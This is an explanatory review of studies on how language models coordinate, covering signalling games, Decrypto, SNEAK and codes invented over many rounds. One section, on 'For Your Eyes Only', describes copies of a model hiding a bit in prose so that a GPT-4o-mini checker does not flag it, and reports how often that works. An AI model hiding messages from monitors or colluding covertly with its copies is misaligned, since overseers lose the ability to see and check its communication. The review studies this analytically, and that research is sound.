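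In more complex games, programs written by newer models coordinate much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier failures came from older models that wrote each program in one go. They gave newer models up to two hours to test and revise programs that would work well with unfamiliar partners, and worded the prompt differently in each run. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, networks trained only with themselves scored 154 with the partner they trained with and −55 with a network from another run. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with a partner from the same run and 137 with one from another run.

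During revision, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to check whether its program depended on one way of playing. The Cat and Dog programs had no such check. Chirra and colleagues did not rerun Cat and Dog, and their setup changed both the models and the time for revision. They found that weaker models coordinated less well, and a comparison without repeated revision suggested that repeated revision was essential for consistently high scores with strangers.

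### Agreeing on principles instead of a code

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. The proposal follows a question from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which asks what rule designers should agree on if their agents will have to cooperate in games that nobody has specified yet. Agreeing that "on" means cat would not answer that question, because it would solve only one game.

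The version the researchers wrote by hand tells agents to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. Agents can test for one by asking whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one in use and whether the players could swap roles. With this text, all 16 pairings in the four-model test scored exactly 5. The researchers also tried giving the models worked examples from three other games. This raised the average score from 3.3 to only 4.3, and with five games per pairing, the difference could be due to chance.

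Programs improved too. The average between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and the share of games that ended at zero or below fell from 51 to 1 percent. In exchange, the average for a program playing with itself fell from 9.75 to 5.50. (The paper lists unchanged failure rates for two programs by the same model, but these contradict its own scores and look like an error.)

The text helped in only some of the games. Among the programs, it helped mainly in Cat and Dog and in the semantic selection game. Among models that chose their moves one at a time, it reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the text, Grok's failure rate in that game rose from 14 to 30 percent because each player waited for the other to go first.

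The text also stopped players from building codes when they had time to do so. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with levers and shapes, a pair that always reveals the answer scores 50. A pair that tries a signal in the first round and guesses wrong can still reach 80 if Alice keeps her code and Bob reverses how he reads it. Without the text, Grok averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both scored exactly 50. Hayler and colleagues consider this excessive caution better than relying on codes that may fail, which is reasonable for a single round but loses many points over ten rounds.

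They also searched for a better text automatically. A language model proposed changes to the wording, and the search kept versions that helped programs from separate runs work together in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The winning text was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It tells players to prefer actions that make sense under several of the ways their partner might interpret them, and to avoid those that work under only one. It helped Grok more than the handwritten text did, and it modestly improved play between different models. For models other than Grok, it brought no gains between separate programs by the same model.

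### Poor reasoning about partners, or a code that was never there

Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models may fail because they reason poorly about how a partner will read a signal, or because they do not notice that no shared code exists. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not distinguish between these causes.

Models can use a partner's point of view when a signal has a meaning that both players can work out. In another one-bit game from the same paper, Bob's lever releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. Bob sees whether she jumps before he decides whether to pull the lever. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so if she jumps, Bob can infer that pulling is safe. Several models wrote programs that found this solution.

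In a hinting game, one player shows a card from their own hand to help a partner identify a target card. Four models that chose their moves directly gave the same hints as people in nearly every test case, including cases where the right hint had nothing visibly in common with the target. These results make it unlikely that the models are generally unable to reason about partners. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, most failures again came from players assuming different conventions. In both games, though, the rules or the cards suggest what a move means, while nothing in Cat and Dog does.

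*Beyond Sally-Anne* tests the effect of missing common ground more directly. Each model in its word-matching game has a profession, and the list contains a word linked to each player's profession, a word loosely linked to both, and a common word linked to neither. When neither player knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is the common word linked to neither. Most models chose a word that fitted their own profession, even though the prompt stated exactly who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession, but did poorly when neither did, unless the prompt told it to think about its partner's knowledge.

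This explanation fits the Gemini game in Cat and Dog less well. The model identified the choice of code as arbitrary but used the light anyway, and its mistake was to treat a 50% chance of winning 10 points as good enough. Hayler and colleagues also found that models were strongly averse to giving up the 5 points, which would push them towards the light whatever they believed about Bob. The success of the written principles doesn't settle the question either, because a model can obey a rule against arbitrary codes without understanding why it helps, as some seem to have done in the ten-round game.

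Varying the penalty for removing the wall would help distinguish these explanations. With a penalty of c, removing the wall is worth 10 − c, so the light is better only if p exceeds 1 − c/20. That threshold is 75 percent for a penalty of 5, 95 percent for 1 and 99.5 percent for 0.1. A model that treats its code as a guess should start removing the wall as the penalty falls, while one that assumes its partner shares the code would keep using the light at any penalty above zero.

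## One bit carried by a written description

A light bulb gives a sender two signals, neither naturally linked to a cat or a dog. A sender can convey far more with prose because both players already know what the words mean. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether one copy of a model can pass a single bit to another copy through ordinary writing.

The sender sees two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", knows which one is the target, and writes a description of each. The receiver, a separate copy of the same model, sees the words and their descriptions but not the sender's reasoning, and has to name the target. Since either word can be the target, the sender has to convey only one bit, although the descriptions could carry much more.

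In the free version of the game, the sender could write anything. In the constrained version, Shirnin and Kudelya warned the sender that another model, which had no information about the game, would check the descriptions and reject any that openly gave the target away. The checker was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. If it flagged a description, the sender could not try again.

### Scoring each pair twice

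A receiver can win a single round by guessing, which works half the time, or by always picking the first word, which works whenever that word is the target. Shirnin and Kudelya therefore play each pair twice, with the words in the same order but the target swapped, and count the pair as a success only if the receiver names the right word both times. The double-pass score is the share of successful pairs.

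Suppose the receiver is right with probability a when the first word is the target and with probability b when the second word is. If the two rounds are independent, it gets both right with probability a × b. Random guessing gives 1/2 × 1/2, or 25 percent. A receiver that always picks the first word has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0. If the receiver is equally accurate for both words, the score is a². An accuracy of 80 percent gives a score of 64 percent, and a score of 90 percent requires an accuracy of about 95 percent.

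The swap also controls for shared preferences. Two copies that both prefer "hotel" to "vessel" would often agree in a matching game, but here acting on that preference wins one round and loses the other. A high score therefore means that the descriptions carried the bit. The players may still have relied on shared habits of writing and reading rather than a code the sender devised for the game.

### What seven models managed

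The table gives double-pass scores on 300 pairs. The "constrained" column scores the receiver's answers regardless of the checker's decisions, and the last column also counts every flagged round as a failure.

| Model | Free | Constrained | Constrained, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24% | 23.33% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39% | 36.67% |
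| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39% | 36.67% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

The free scores are a poor measure of coordination, because senders often just stated which word was the target. More surprisingly, two models scored below 80 percent when they were allowed to do that.

Under the constraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 4 points, and its score after the check corresponds to getting about 96 percent of individual rounds right. Every other model dropped to 65 percent or lower. The two models at 36.67 percent still did better than chance, since the margin of error with 300 pairs is about 5.5 points either way, but that score corresponds to getting only about 61 percent of rounds right.

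The check made little difference to most models, but gpt-oss-120b lost 15 points, so a good part of its apparent success came from markers that a casual reader could spot. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) also found that models give too much away when only some readers are supposed to understand. In its experiments, models described a picture so that some players, but not all, would recognise it. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the most games, yet 59 percent of its clues were obvious to everyone. Overly literal writing could explain why the checker flagged gpt-oss-120b so often, but not why most receivers did so much worse even before the check, because a literal clue is easy for the receiver too.

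The type of word pair hardly affected the scores. A third of the pairs were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a third were abstract words and a third were concrete ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96, 96 and 97 percent on the three groups under the constraint, although Shirnin and Kudelya had expected near-synonyms to be harder because their descriptions would be more alike. Most other models also scored about the same on all three groups.

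They also reversed the sender's aim on 30 pairs, telling it to make its copy choose the wrong word while the receiver still tried to find the right one. A sender that can point to either word should be able to do this by pointing to the wrong one. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on only 23 of the 30 pairs in the free version, and on all 30 under the constraint, where it kept using the same kinds of signal as before. After the check, Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded on 12 pairs and gpt-oss-120b on 7, which is about what guessing would give. All three models had succeeded on these same pairs in the ordinary game.

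### Failed signals and unfinished answers

DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall from 98.33 to 24 percent probably happened because the model ran out of tokens (words or pieces of words), not because it was guessing. The sender had at most 2,500 tokens for its reasoning and both descriptions together, and the round counted as a failure if the sender ran out before completing the descriptions. When Shirnin and Kudelya read the outputs, they found that this model often kept revising its plan for hiding the signal until it hit the limit.

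A score of 24 percent could come from two very different situations. If the sender finished every answer and the receiver guessed, the expected score would be 25 percent and no information would get through. If the sender finished only 49 percent of its answers but the receiver read every finished one correctly, the score would be 0.49², or 24 percent, and the copies would pass about half a bit per round on average. Shirnin and Kudelya don't report how many answers went unfinished, so readers can't tell these situations apart from the score.

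Gemini 3 Flash sometimes hit the limit too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8.67 percent, which is far below chance, so guessing can't explain it. Something else must have gone wrong, such as unfinished answers or a receiver that favoured one of the words. The constrained scores therefore partly measure how quickly a model settles on a plan. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the larger V4 Pro under the constraint, although it trailed by almost 19 points in the free version.

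Shirnin and Kudelya based the limit on trial runs without one, in which successful attempts nearly always ended well before 2,500 tokens and longer attempts were stuck in a loop. But they did not try other limits, so some of the models that ran out of tokens might have finished with a higher limit.

### Copies and other models as readers

If copies of a model succeed because they share habits, a different model should read the same descriptions less accurately. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with three models and 30 pairs, under the constraint and after the check.

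| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro reads | gpt-oss-120b reads | Qwen 3.6 Plus reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.33% | 100% | 66.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The same-model scores of 100 percent were guaranteed, because Shirnin and Kudelya picked these 30 pairs for the fact that all three models had already succeeded on them when playing with copies of themselves. This kind of selection can make copies seem better than other models even when they aren't. Suppose every receiver, copy or not, had a 60 percent chance of succeeding on any pair. If an experimenter kept only the pairs on which the copy had succeeded, the copy would score 100 percent and the other models would still score about 60 percent.

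How much this matters depends on the sender. On all 300 pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded with their own copies less than 40 percent of the time, so their perfect scores here come almost entirely from the selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 91.67 percent of all pairs, so selecting its successes changed little. Its descriptions seem to work better for its own copy than for the other two models, but Gemini may just be a better reader, since it also did best with the other models' descriptions. The table can't separate the effect of reading skill from the effect of being the same model as the writer.

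Most of the mixed pairings did clearly better than chance, so other models can understand some of what a model writes for its copy. The weakest pairing, Qwen to gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 12 of 30 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. A fairer test would give every sender's descriptions for all 300 pairs to every receiver.

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison without selecting for success. The sender described one of ten images in a private code it had invented. The receiver either was given this code or had to devise its own for the same ten images. When the images were flags and the sender was GPT-4o, a GPT-4o receiver without the sender's code found the right image 71 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for Qwen2-VL and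 22 percent for Pixtral. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

When the receivers got the code, their scores rose to 98, 94 and 88 percent. Most of GPT-4o's advantage over the other two therefore came from guessing the sender's code better, not from using a known code better. Without the code, pairs of copies scored higher than mixed pairs for all three senders on all three sets of images. These are older models, but this result is better evidence for a same-model advantage than the table of 30 pairs.

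A stronger reader can nevertheless do better than a copy of the writer. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. A reader then had to choose which of two stories went with a given word, so guessing would succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 87 percent of the time on DeepSeek V3.2's stories, compared with 78 percent for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek did worse on stories by Opus, Sonnet and Llama than those models did on their own. The writers were trying not to communicate the word, so they had no code for a copy to share, and the reader's ability may have mattered more.

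The same-family advantage also seems to vanish when nothing is hidden. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), Llama and Qwen models wrote explanations of concepts for other models to apply. Agreement was only 0.003 higher on a 0-to-1 scale when the writer and reader came from the same family, a difference within the margin of error.

The advantage may arise because a model's own text is more predictable to it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared five chat models and found that each was less uncertain about the next token when processing its own responses than when processing any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested and strongest in the largest. A copy may therefore be better at noticing something deliberate in a text, although the study did not test hidden signals.

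A model with such sensitivity may still fail to recognise its own writing when asked. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models say which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Receivers in the description game never had to make that judgment, because Shirnin and Kudelya told every receiver that it had written the descriptions itself, even when a different model had. They also told senders that they were writing for a future copy of themselves. The mixed pairings therefore show how far the models' habits overlap by accident. Models told that their partner was a different model might do better or worse.

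### What the players already knew

In Cat and Dog, by contrast, Hayler and colleagues found that telling models they were playing a copy did not lead them to a reliable code. Part of the difference is that a written description can carry more information than a bulb, but Shirnin and Kudelya also gave their players more help. Before writing the descriptions, the sender had to explain how its copy would recover the target. It wrote both descriptions in one answer, so it could plan the contrast between them, whereas Alice chose a signal for one animal at a time.

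The receiver also had the advantage of knowing that one of the two words was the target and that the descriptions contained a deliberate signal. Outside a game, a model reading another's text would first have to suspect that it contained a signal. Shirnin and Kudelya informally tried a few times with receivers that had no warning, and saw no successful coordination. They did not test this systematically, so the result is only a hint that such signals might not work in ordinary use.

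The check was also easy to pass. Shirnin and Kudelya told GPT-4o-mini to flag only explicit, obvious markers, so it was not looking for codes. They reviewed 100 of its decisions by hand to confirm that it followed this instruction. A score after the check therefore measures signals that a casual reader would miss, and a deliberate search might catch many of them.

Other features of the experiment could have made the scores too low. Each sender had one attempt, so a model whose first idea failed the check could not try another. Models that realised they were being tested might also have held back. Shirnin and Kudelya used one prompt per role, only in English and with randomness set as low as possible, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with different wording.

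## Hints that a partner must read and an eavesdropper must not

The checker in the description game looked at each text once, flagged only obvious markers and was never told what it had missed. In the board game Decrypto, the observer is a much tougher opponent who sees every hint, guesses what it means and is then shown the answer. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapted the game for language models.

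Alice and Bob play as a team against Eve. They share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. Each turn, Alice alone sees a code, a three-digit number made of different digits from 1 to 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 codes, so she has to convey log2 24, or about 4.6 bits, and slightly less in later turns because no code repeats. For each digit in order, she gives a public hint of one or two words. The hint must refer to the meaning of that digit's keyword, not its spelling or sound, and must rely on public knowledge.

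Bob and Eve then guess the number separately, and everyone sees the number and both guesses. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. They win if they survive eight turns.

### Two turns of a game

In a sample game from the paper, the keywords are "condition", "task", "issue" and "device", and the first number is 3-1-4. Alice's hints are "problem", "pristine" and "iphone". Bob can match them to "issue", "condition" and "device", and he guesses correctly. Eve has no basis for a guess, so her chance of being right is 1 in 24, and she wrongly guesses 2-1-3.

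The next number is 3-4-1, and the hints are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". Bob gets it right again, although he has to know that programmers report issues on GitHub. Eve guesses 2-4-1. She learned in the first turn that "iphone" stood for 4 and "pristine" for 1, so she matches "xbox" to 4 and "shampoo" to 1. That leaves only 2-4-1 and 3-4-1, which raises her chance to 1 in 2.

Eve can make this progress only because the numbers are revealed. Without them, she could still sort the hints by theme, putting phones with game consoles, but she couldn't tell which digit each theme stood for. There are 24 ways to assign four digits to four themes, so her chance of guessing right would stay at 1 in 24 however well she sorted. From one revealed number, she can match three of the themes to their digits and get the fourth by elimination.

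By the last turn, the public record matches 21 hints to digits, about five hints per digit. An Eve who ignored this record and guessed at random among the unused numbers would intercept twice in only about 6 percent of eight-turn games.

Alice therefore has to weigh the risk that her partner misunderstands the hints against the risk that Eve intercepts the number. Lupu and colleagues write the value of a set of hints as β log P(read) + ε log(1 − P(Eve)). P(read) is the probability that a reader who knows the keywords gets the number from the plain meaning of the hints, and P(Eve) is the probability that Eve gets it. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, reflect how much a misunderstanding and an interception, respectively, would matter on that turn.

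Suppose Bob reads plain hints correctly with probability 0.95 and Eve intercepts them with probability 0.6, while for oblique hints the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With both weights at 1, plain hints score 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and oblique hints score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so Alice should choose the oblique hints. If Eve has intercepted nothing by the eighth turn, one interception can't lose the game, so ε, the weight on Eve, is 0 and the plain hints are better. Bob should allow for this too, because the hints he can expect depend on the weight Alice gives to Eve at that point.

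### Compatible or private

Lupu and colleagues also built simple players that use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Some players use GloVe embeddings and others use Word2Vec. For each digit, Alice picks a hint at random from the K nouns most similar to that digit's keyword, leaving out nouns she has already used and nouns closer to another keyword. Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword, so he never makes a mistake if he uses the same embedding as Alice.

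When K is small, a GloVe player and a Word2Vec player understand each other well, but the hints stay close to the keywords, and therefore to each other, which makes them easier for Eve to intercept. When K is large, the hints are harder to intercept and two players with the same embedding do very well, but mixed pairs do badly. Above K = 128, most of their games end in two misunderstandings. With K at 50, a GloVe Alice might use "oil" as a hint for "fire", but in Word2Vec "oil" isn't among the 1,000 nouns closest to "fire".

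Alice can make her hints more private by using more distant associations, but a partner who doesn't share those associations will understand the hints no better than Eve does. The main tests used Llama 3.1-70B as Eve, and the pattern also held when Eve was an embedding player.

The rules magnify small differences between partners, because Bob has to be right in at least seven of eight turns while Eve needs only two successes. If Bob reads each hint correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, he gets the entire number right in about 73 percent of turns. He would then be right in at least seven turns in only about 32 percent of eight-turn games.

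An observer can also fail because it doesn't know that a code is in use. In the image game of Carmeli and colleagues, GPT-4o senders also invented codes meant to be short rather than secret. A receiver that took these messages for ordinary language was 10 to 15 points less accurate on flags and 30 to 40 points less accurate on pictures of geometric shapes. Unlike Eve, that receiver had no record of past answers to learn from.

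### Language models and ten human games

The language models in the Decrypto study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites those scores as the results for this game.

Embedding players with K set to 16 did better than every language model tested, even when a GloVe player was paired with a Word2Vec player. Most teams of language models rarely survived eight turns, mainly because their hints were too obvious. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B followed "steed", "charger" and "mount" with "beast" as hints for "horse", and followed "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" with "shelter" for "house".

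Pairs of copies of the same language model had no advantage over mixed pairs. How often a team misunderstood its hints depended mainly on which model played Bob. In the description game, by contrast, copies seemed to understand each other better. The results may differ because the hints in this game were literal, and a synonym for "house" doesn't depend on habits that only a copy would share. Copies also misread each other, as when one Llama 3.1-8B gave "biology" as a hint for "cell" and the copy playing Bob took it as a hint for "mother".

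Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B. They then replayed the games with a model in place of either Bob or Eve, keeping Alice's original hints. The table gives averages over three runs of the ten games. A team can have at most 20 misunderstandings per run, because each game ends at the second one.

| Player | Misunderstandings as Bob | Games won as Bob | Interceptions as Eve | Games people won against this Eve |
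|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11 | 40% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 14 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 15 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 10 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3% | 8.3 | 47% |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 9 | 20% |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 8 | 40% |

(The paper's text says people won 33 percent of games against even the strongest Eves, but its own table gives 20 percent.)

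Only Claude 3.7 had nearly as few misunderstandings as the human Bobs. The embedding players lost every game as Bob, so their strong results elsewhere depended on agreeing on a method in advance with a similar partner. Success with other models also did not predict success with people. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest language model in games among models, but as Bob to a human Alice it had more misunderstandings than GPT-4o.

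Ten games are too few for precise win rates, since 40 percent is just four wins. The replays also put the models at a disadvantage. The human Alice wrote her hints for the person beside her and could adjust after his mistakes, but she couldn't adjust to a model that replaced him later.

### Whether Alice can predict Eve

To choose good hints, Alice needs some idea of how Eve will interpret them. Lupu and colleagues therefore asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess right after they gave their hints. Eve intercepted about 52 percent of the time. If that rate held in every turn, fewer than 3 percent of teams would get through eight turns without a second interception.

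All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, even the first, when Eve can only guess at random. In the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 both wrongly assumed that Eve knew the four keywords. When a revised prompt stressed that she did not, o1 still predicted that she would get the number right. Llama wrote that Eve's guess would probably be random.

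Llama nevertheless had the lowest accuracy, which reflects the measure more than Llama's reasoning. A model that correctly treats Eve's first guess as random will usually name the wrong number, while one that always predicts an interception is right about half the time.

These models gave hints they expected Eve to read, when they ought to have chosen different ones. But they were asked about Eve only after giving the hints, and their answers were not kept in their record of the game. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would give better hints if it had to predict Eve's guess first. Lupu and colleagues suspect that training on problems with definite answers makes models reluctant to treat a guess as random, but they did not test this.

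Models playing Eve had trouble reconstructing their own earlier beliefs. Each model first guessed the keywords, then in a separate run was told the real ones and asked what it would have guessed before learning them. Most models avoided repeating the real keywords, but none matched its earlier guess more than 10 percent of the time. The standard was strict, since all four words had to match. The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 compares the models' shortcomings to those seen in children under five.

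### What a shared secret is worth

The spoken word game Connections shows how hard it is to give a partner a hint that an equally knowledgeable observer can't read. One player, the setter, picks a word and reveals its first letter. Another player gives a clue to any word that starts with the revealed letters, and the team earns the next letter if a teammate solves the clue and the setter doesn't.

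Parikh and Ghosal (2026), in *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, work out the best clue when all players are equally likely to solve it. With one teammate and a probability p of solving the clue, the team succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at only 25 percent when p = 0.5. Decrypto's keywords let a team exceed this limit because they make Bob more likely than Eve to solve the clue.

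In 19 games with GPT-4o in every role, the team earned a letter in only about 7 percent of roughly 1,600 rounds. The setter blocked the clue in 46 percent, and the teammate guessed wrong in 47 percent. The 25 percent limit assumes that the players solve clues independently, but copies of a model probably tend to solve and miss the same ones. If so, it is especially hard to write a clue that the teammate solves and a setter running the same model misses.

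Newer models still reveal a lot even when the partner knows the secret. In *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), models write a hint of up to five words about a secret word from a list of about 12. An ally who knows the secret must pick this hint out from five decoys written without knowing the secret, and an observer must work out the secret. For example, if the secret is "hat", the hint "rabbit" helps the ally without giving much away. Three older language models play both the ally and the observer. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

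| Writer | Ally's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 |

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. Avsian and Heck collected three human hints for each word and counted only the best, while each model had one try. They also told people to avoid a word's most distinctive feature if it would make the secret easy to guess, but told models to look for a property that "uniquely characterizes the secret". Following that instruction would help the observer. When Gemma wrote a second hint based on its first, the observer's score fell from 59 to 26, but the ally's also fell, from 92 to 63.

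Stronger models can use a shared secret when they know they have one. In the picture game of Ahuja and colleagues, two players received a set of stories that their opponents hadn't seen. Gemini 2.5 Pro hinted at a picture of a turkey by alluding to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner. Among the strongest models, sharing the stories cut the share of clues obvious to everyone by 30 to 50 percent.

Ahuja and colleagues then gave the same stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but in some games didn't tell either model that the other had them. In those games, GPT-5 drew on the stories in only 20 percent of its clues, down from 93 percent when it knew. Gemini still did so in 83 percent, down from 96, and its clues scored slightly more points than when it knew. Its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared stories only about 5 percent of the time. The stories seem to have shaped Gemini's clues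 without any plan to exclude the other players, so shared background can make a message selective even when the sender doesn't intend it.

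## Two agents inventing a code over 200 rounds

In Decrypto, the players share four keywords and hint at them in ordinary English. The players in *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) had neither aid, but they had more time. Two copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 200 rounds of a signalling game with messages such as "ABA", which meant nothing at the start.

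The game has eight objects, one for each combination of red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In each round, both players see the same four of these objects, and the sender also knows which one is the target. The sender writes two or three letters from a short alphabet and the receiver picks one of the four objects, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. Both then learn the true target, whereas the urn players learn only whether they won. Talebirad and colleagues varied the alphabet and the message length to allow from 4 to 125 possible messages, or 2 to about 7 bits.

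The prompt told the sender to reuse the same message for the same object and to give different objects different messages, and it told the receiver to learn the sender's conventions. The results therefore show how well the models carry out a plan for a code, but give little evidence of whether they would think of one themselves.

This advice also discouraged them from taking a shortcut. Both players see the same four objects, so they can identify the target every time with only four messages, for instance by giving its place in alphabetical order. A code that names each object the same way in every round needs eight messages.

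### Five kinds of memory

The prompt showed each player the last 20 rounds, including the message, the target and whether the receiver had been right. One group of players had only this window, while the other four also had some kind of lasting record. The table gives results for 27 possible messages, averaged over the last 50 rounds of three runs.

| Record added to the 20-round window | Accuracy | Objects sharing a message |
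|---|---|---|
| Public table of which messages had worked | 82.7% | 25% |
| None | 66.0% | 75% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words | 65.3% | 25% |
| Private list of ten entries | 52.7% | 62.5% |
| Private list plus a general note | 46.0% | 45.8% |

Players with the public table had much less to agree on by themselves, because the program that ran the game compiled it. Players with a notebook rewrote all of it every round. Players with a list could add or edit one entry at a time, and they did worse than players with no record at all, because outdated and contradictory entries piled up. The general note was meant for insights such as "the first letter stands for colour", but by round 30 it had usually stopped changing and consisted of reminders that were already in the prompt.

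The last column measures collisions. Talebirad and colleagues counted an object as colliding if the sender's most frequent message for it was also the most frequent message for another object. Without a lasting record, three quarters of the objects collided, but the receiver was still right two thirds of the time.

### What a collision costs

Suppose the sender uses AAA for both the small red circle and the small blue circle, and each of the other six objects has its own message. A receiver who knows the code and gets AAA is in doubt only if both circles are among the four objects shown. When one circle is the target, the other is among the three remaining objects with probability 3/7, and the receiver then guesses wrong half the time, so the pair fails in 3/14, or 21 percent, of these rounds. If all eight objects are equally likely to be the target, one of the two circles is the target in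 a quarter of rounds, so the shared message lowers accuracy only from 100 to about 95 percent.

If all eight objects shared messages in pairs, accuracy would still be 79 percent. If the sender used only two messages, each for four objects, accuracy would fall to 49 percent, which is the best a fixed one-bit code can do here and a useful comparison for the results below.

### Spare messages as room for repair

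The next table compares players who had a notebook with players who had only the window. It again covers the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | Bits | Letters per message | Runs | Notebook | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 9 | 3.17 | 2 | 1 | 68% | 54% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 76% | 72% |
| 25 | 4.64 | 2 | 3 | 86.7% | 74.7% |
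| 27 | 4.75 | 3 | 3 | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| 64 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| 125 | 6.97 | 3 | 1 | 90% | 68% |

Eight messages are exactly enough for eight objects, but players with eight messages did only slightly better than a perfect one-bit code would. Talebirad and colleagues report that these runs split into two groups, with some ending at an accuracy of at least 66 percent and the rest staying at or below 56 percent. With 25 messages and a notebook, all three runs ended close to 87 percent, and the gap between the two settings is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.024).

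Their explanation is that a collision in the first few rounds is hard to repair when there are only as many messages as objects. In the example with the two circles, seven messages cover all eight objects, which leaves one, say BBB, unused. The sender can fix the collision by moving one circle to BBB. But a sender who has lost track of which message is unused and picks one of the other seven at random will hit BBB only one time in seven, and will otherwise create a new collision. With 25 possible messages, 18 of the other 24 are unused, so a random choice avoids a new collision three times out of four. The receiver must then accept the new meaning despite a record full of rounds in which AAA stood for that circle.

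Spare signals help repair a code only while they remain unused. The proof by Hu and colleagues implies that urn players can get stuck in partial pooling even with 25 signals, because the surplus signals can become extra names for other objects.

The evidence for this account has some gaps. The difference between 56 and 66 percent is five rounds out of 50, and luck would typically move a run's score by about seven points, so the two groups may differ less than they appear to. The groups also differed in message length. Players with eight messages had to write three letters and those with 25 only two, and Talebirad and colleagues found that three-letter codes did worse at similar capacities. Notebook players with 27 three-letter messages, which is more than enough, averaged just 65.3 percent.

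Collisions can't explain most of the errors either. In one notebook run with 27 messages, no two objects had the same usual message, but accuracy was only 58 percent. If the senders had always used their usual messages, a receiver who knew the code would never have been wrong. Talebirad and colleagues found that receivers generally read messages almost as well as the best fixed reading would allow, so many of the errors probably came from senders who didn't stick to their usual messages.

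### A notebook or a longer window

Without a notebook, accuracy fell from 74.7 percent with 25 messages to 58 percent with 64. In one run with 64 messages, every object shared its usual message with another object. An obvious explanation is that a window of 20 rounds is too short to keep track of so many messages, so Talebirad and colleagues changed its length.

With 64 messages and no notebook, accuracy was 50, 34, 52 and 52 percent when the agents saw the last 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. A pair with a notebook reached 94 percent while seeing only the last 10. With 25 messages and no notebook, a longer window helped up to a point. Accuracy rose from 46 percent with 5 rounds to 80 percent with 20, then fell to 70 percent with 40.

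Twenty rounds should be enough for a consistent sender. If all objects are equally likely, a given object is missing from the last 20 targets only about 7 percent of the time, so the sender can nearly always look up what it sent last time. More likely, senders kept trying new messages for old objects, and with 64 to choose from, no message was used very often. A notebook helps because it keeps the current code in one place, so the player doesn't have to work it out again from past rounds.

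This evidence is limited, however. Each window length had a single run. The drop at 64 messages appeared in two of three runs, which is too few to rule out chance, and the one run with 125 messages partly recovered. All players were copies of the same small model.

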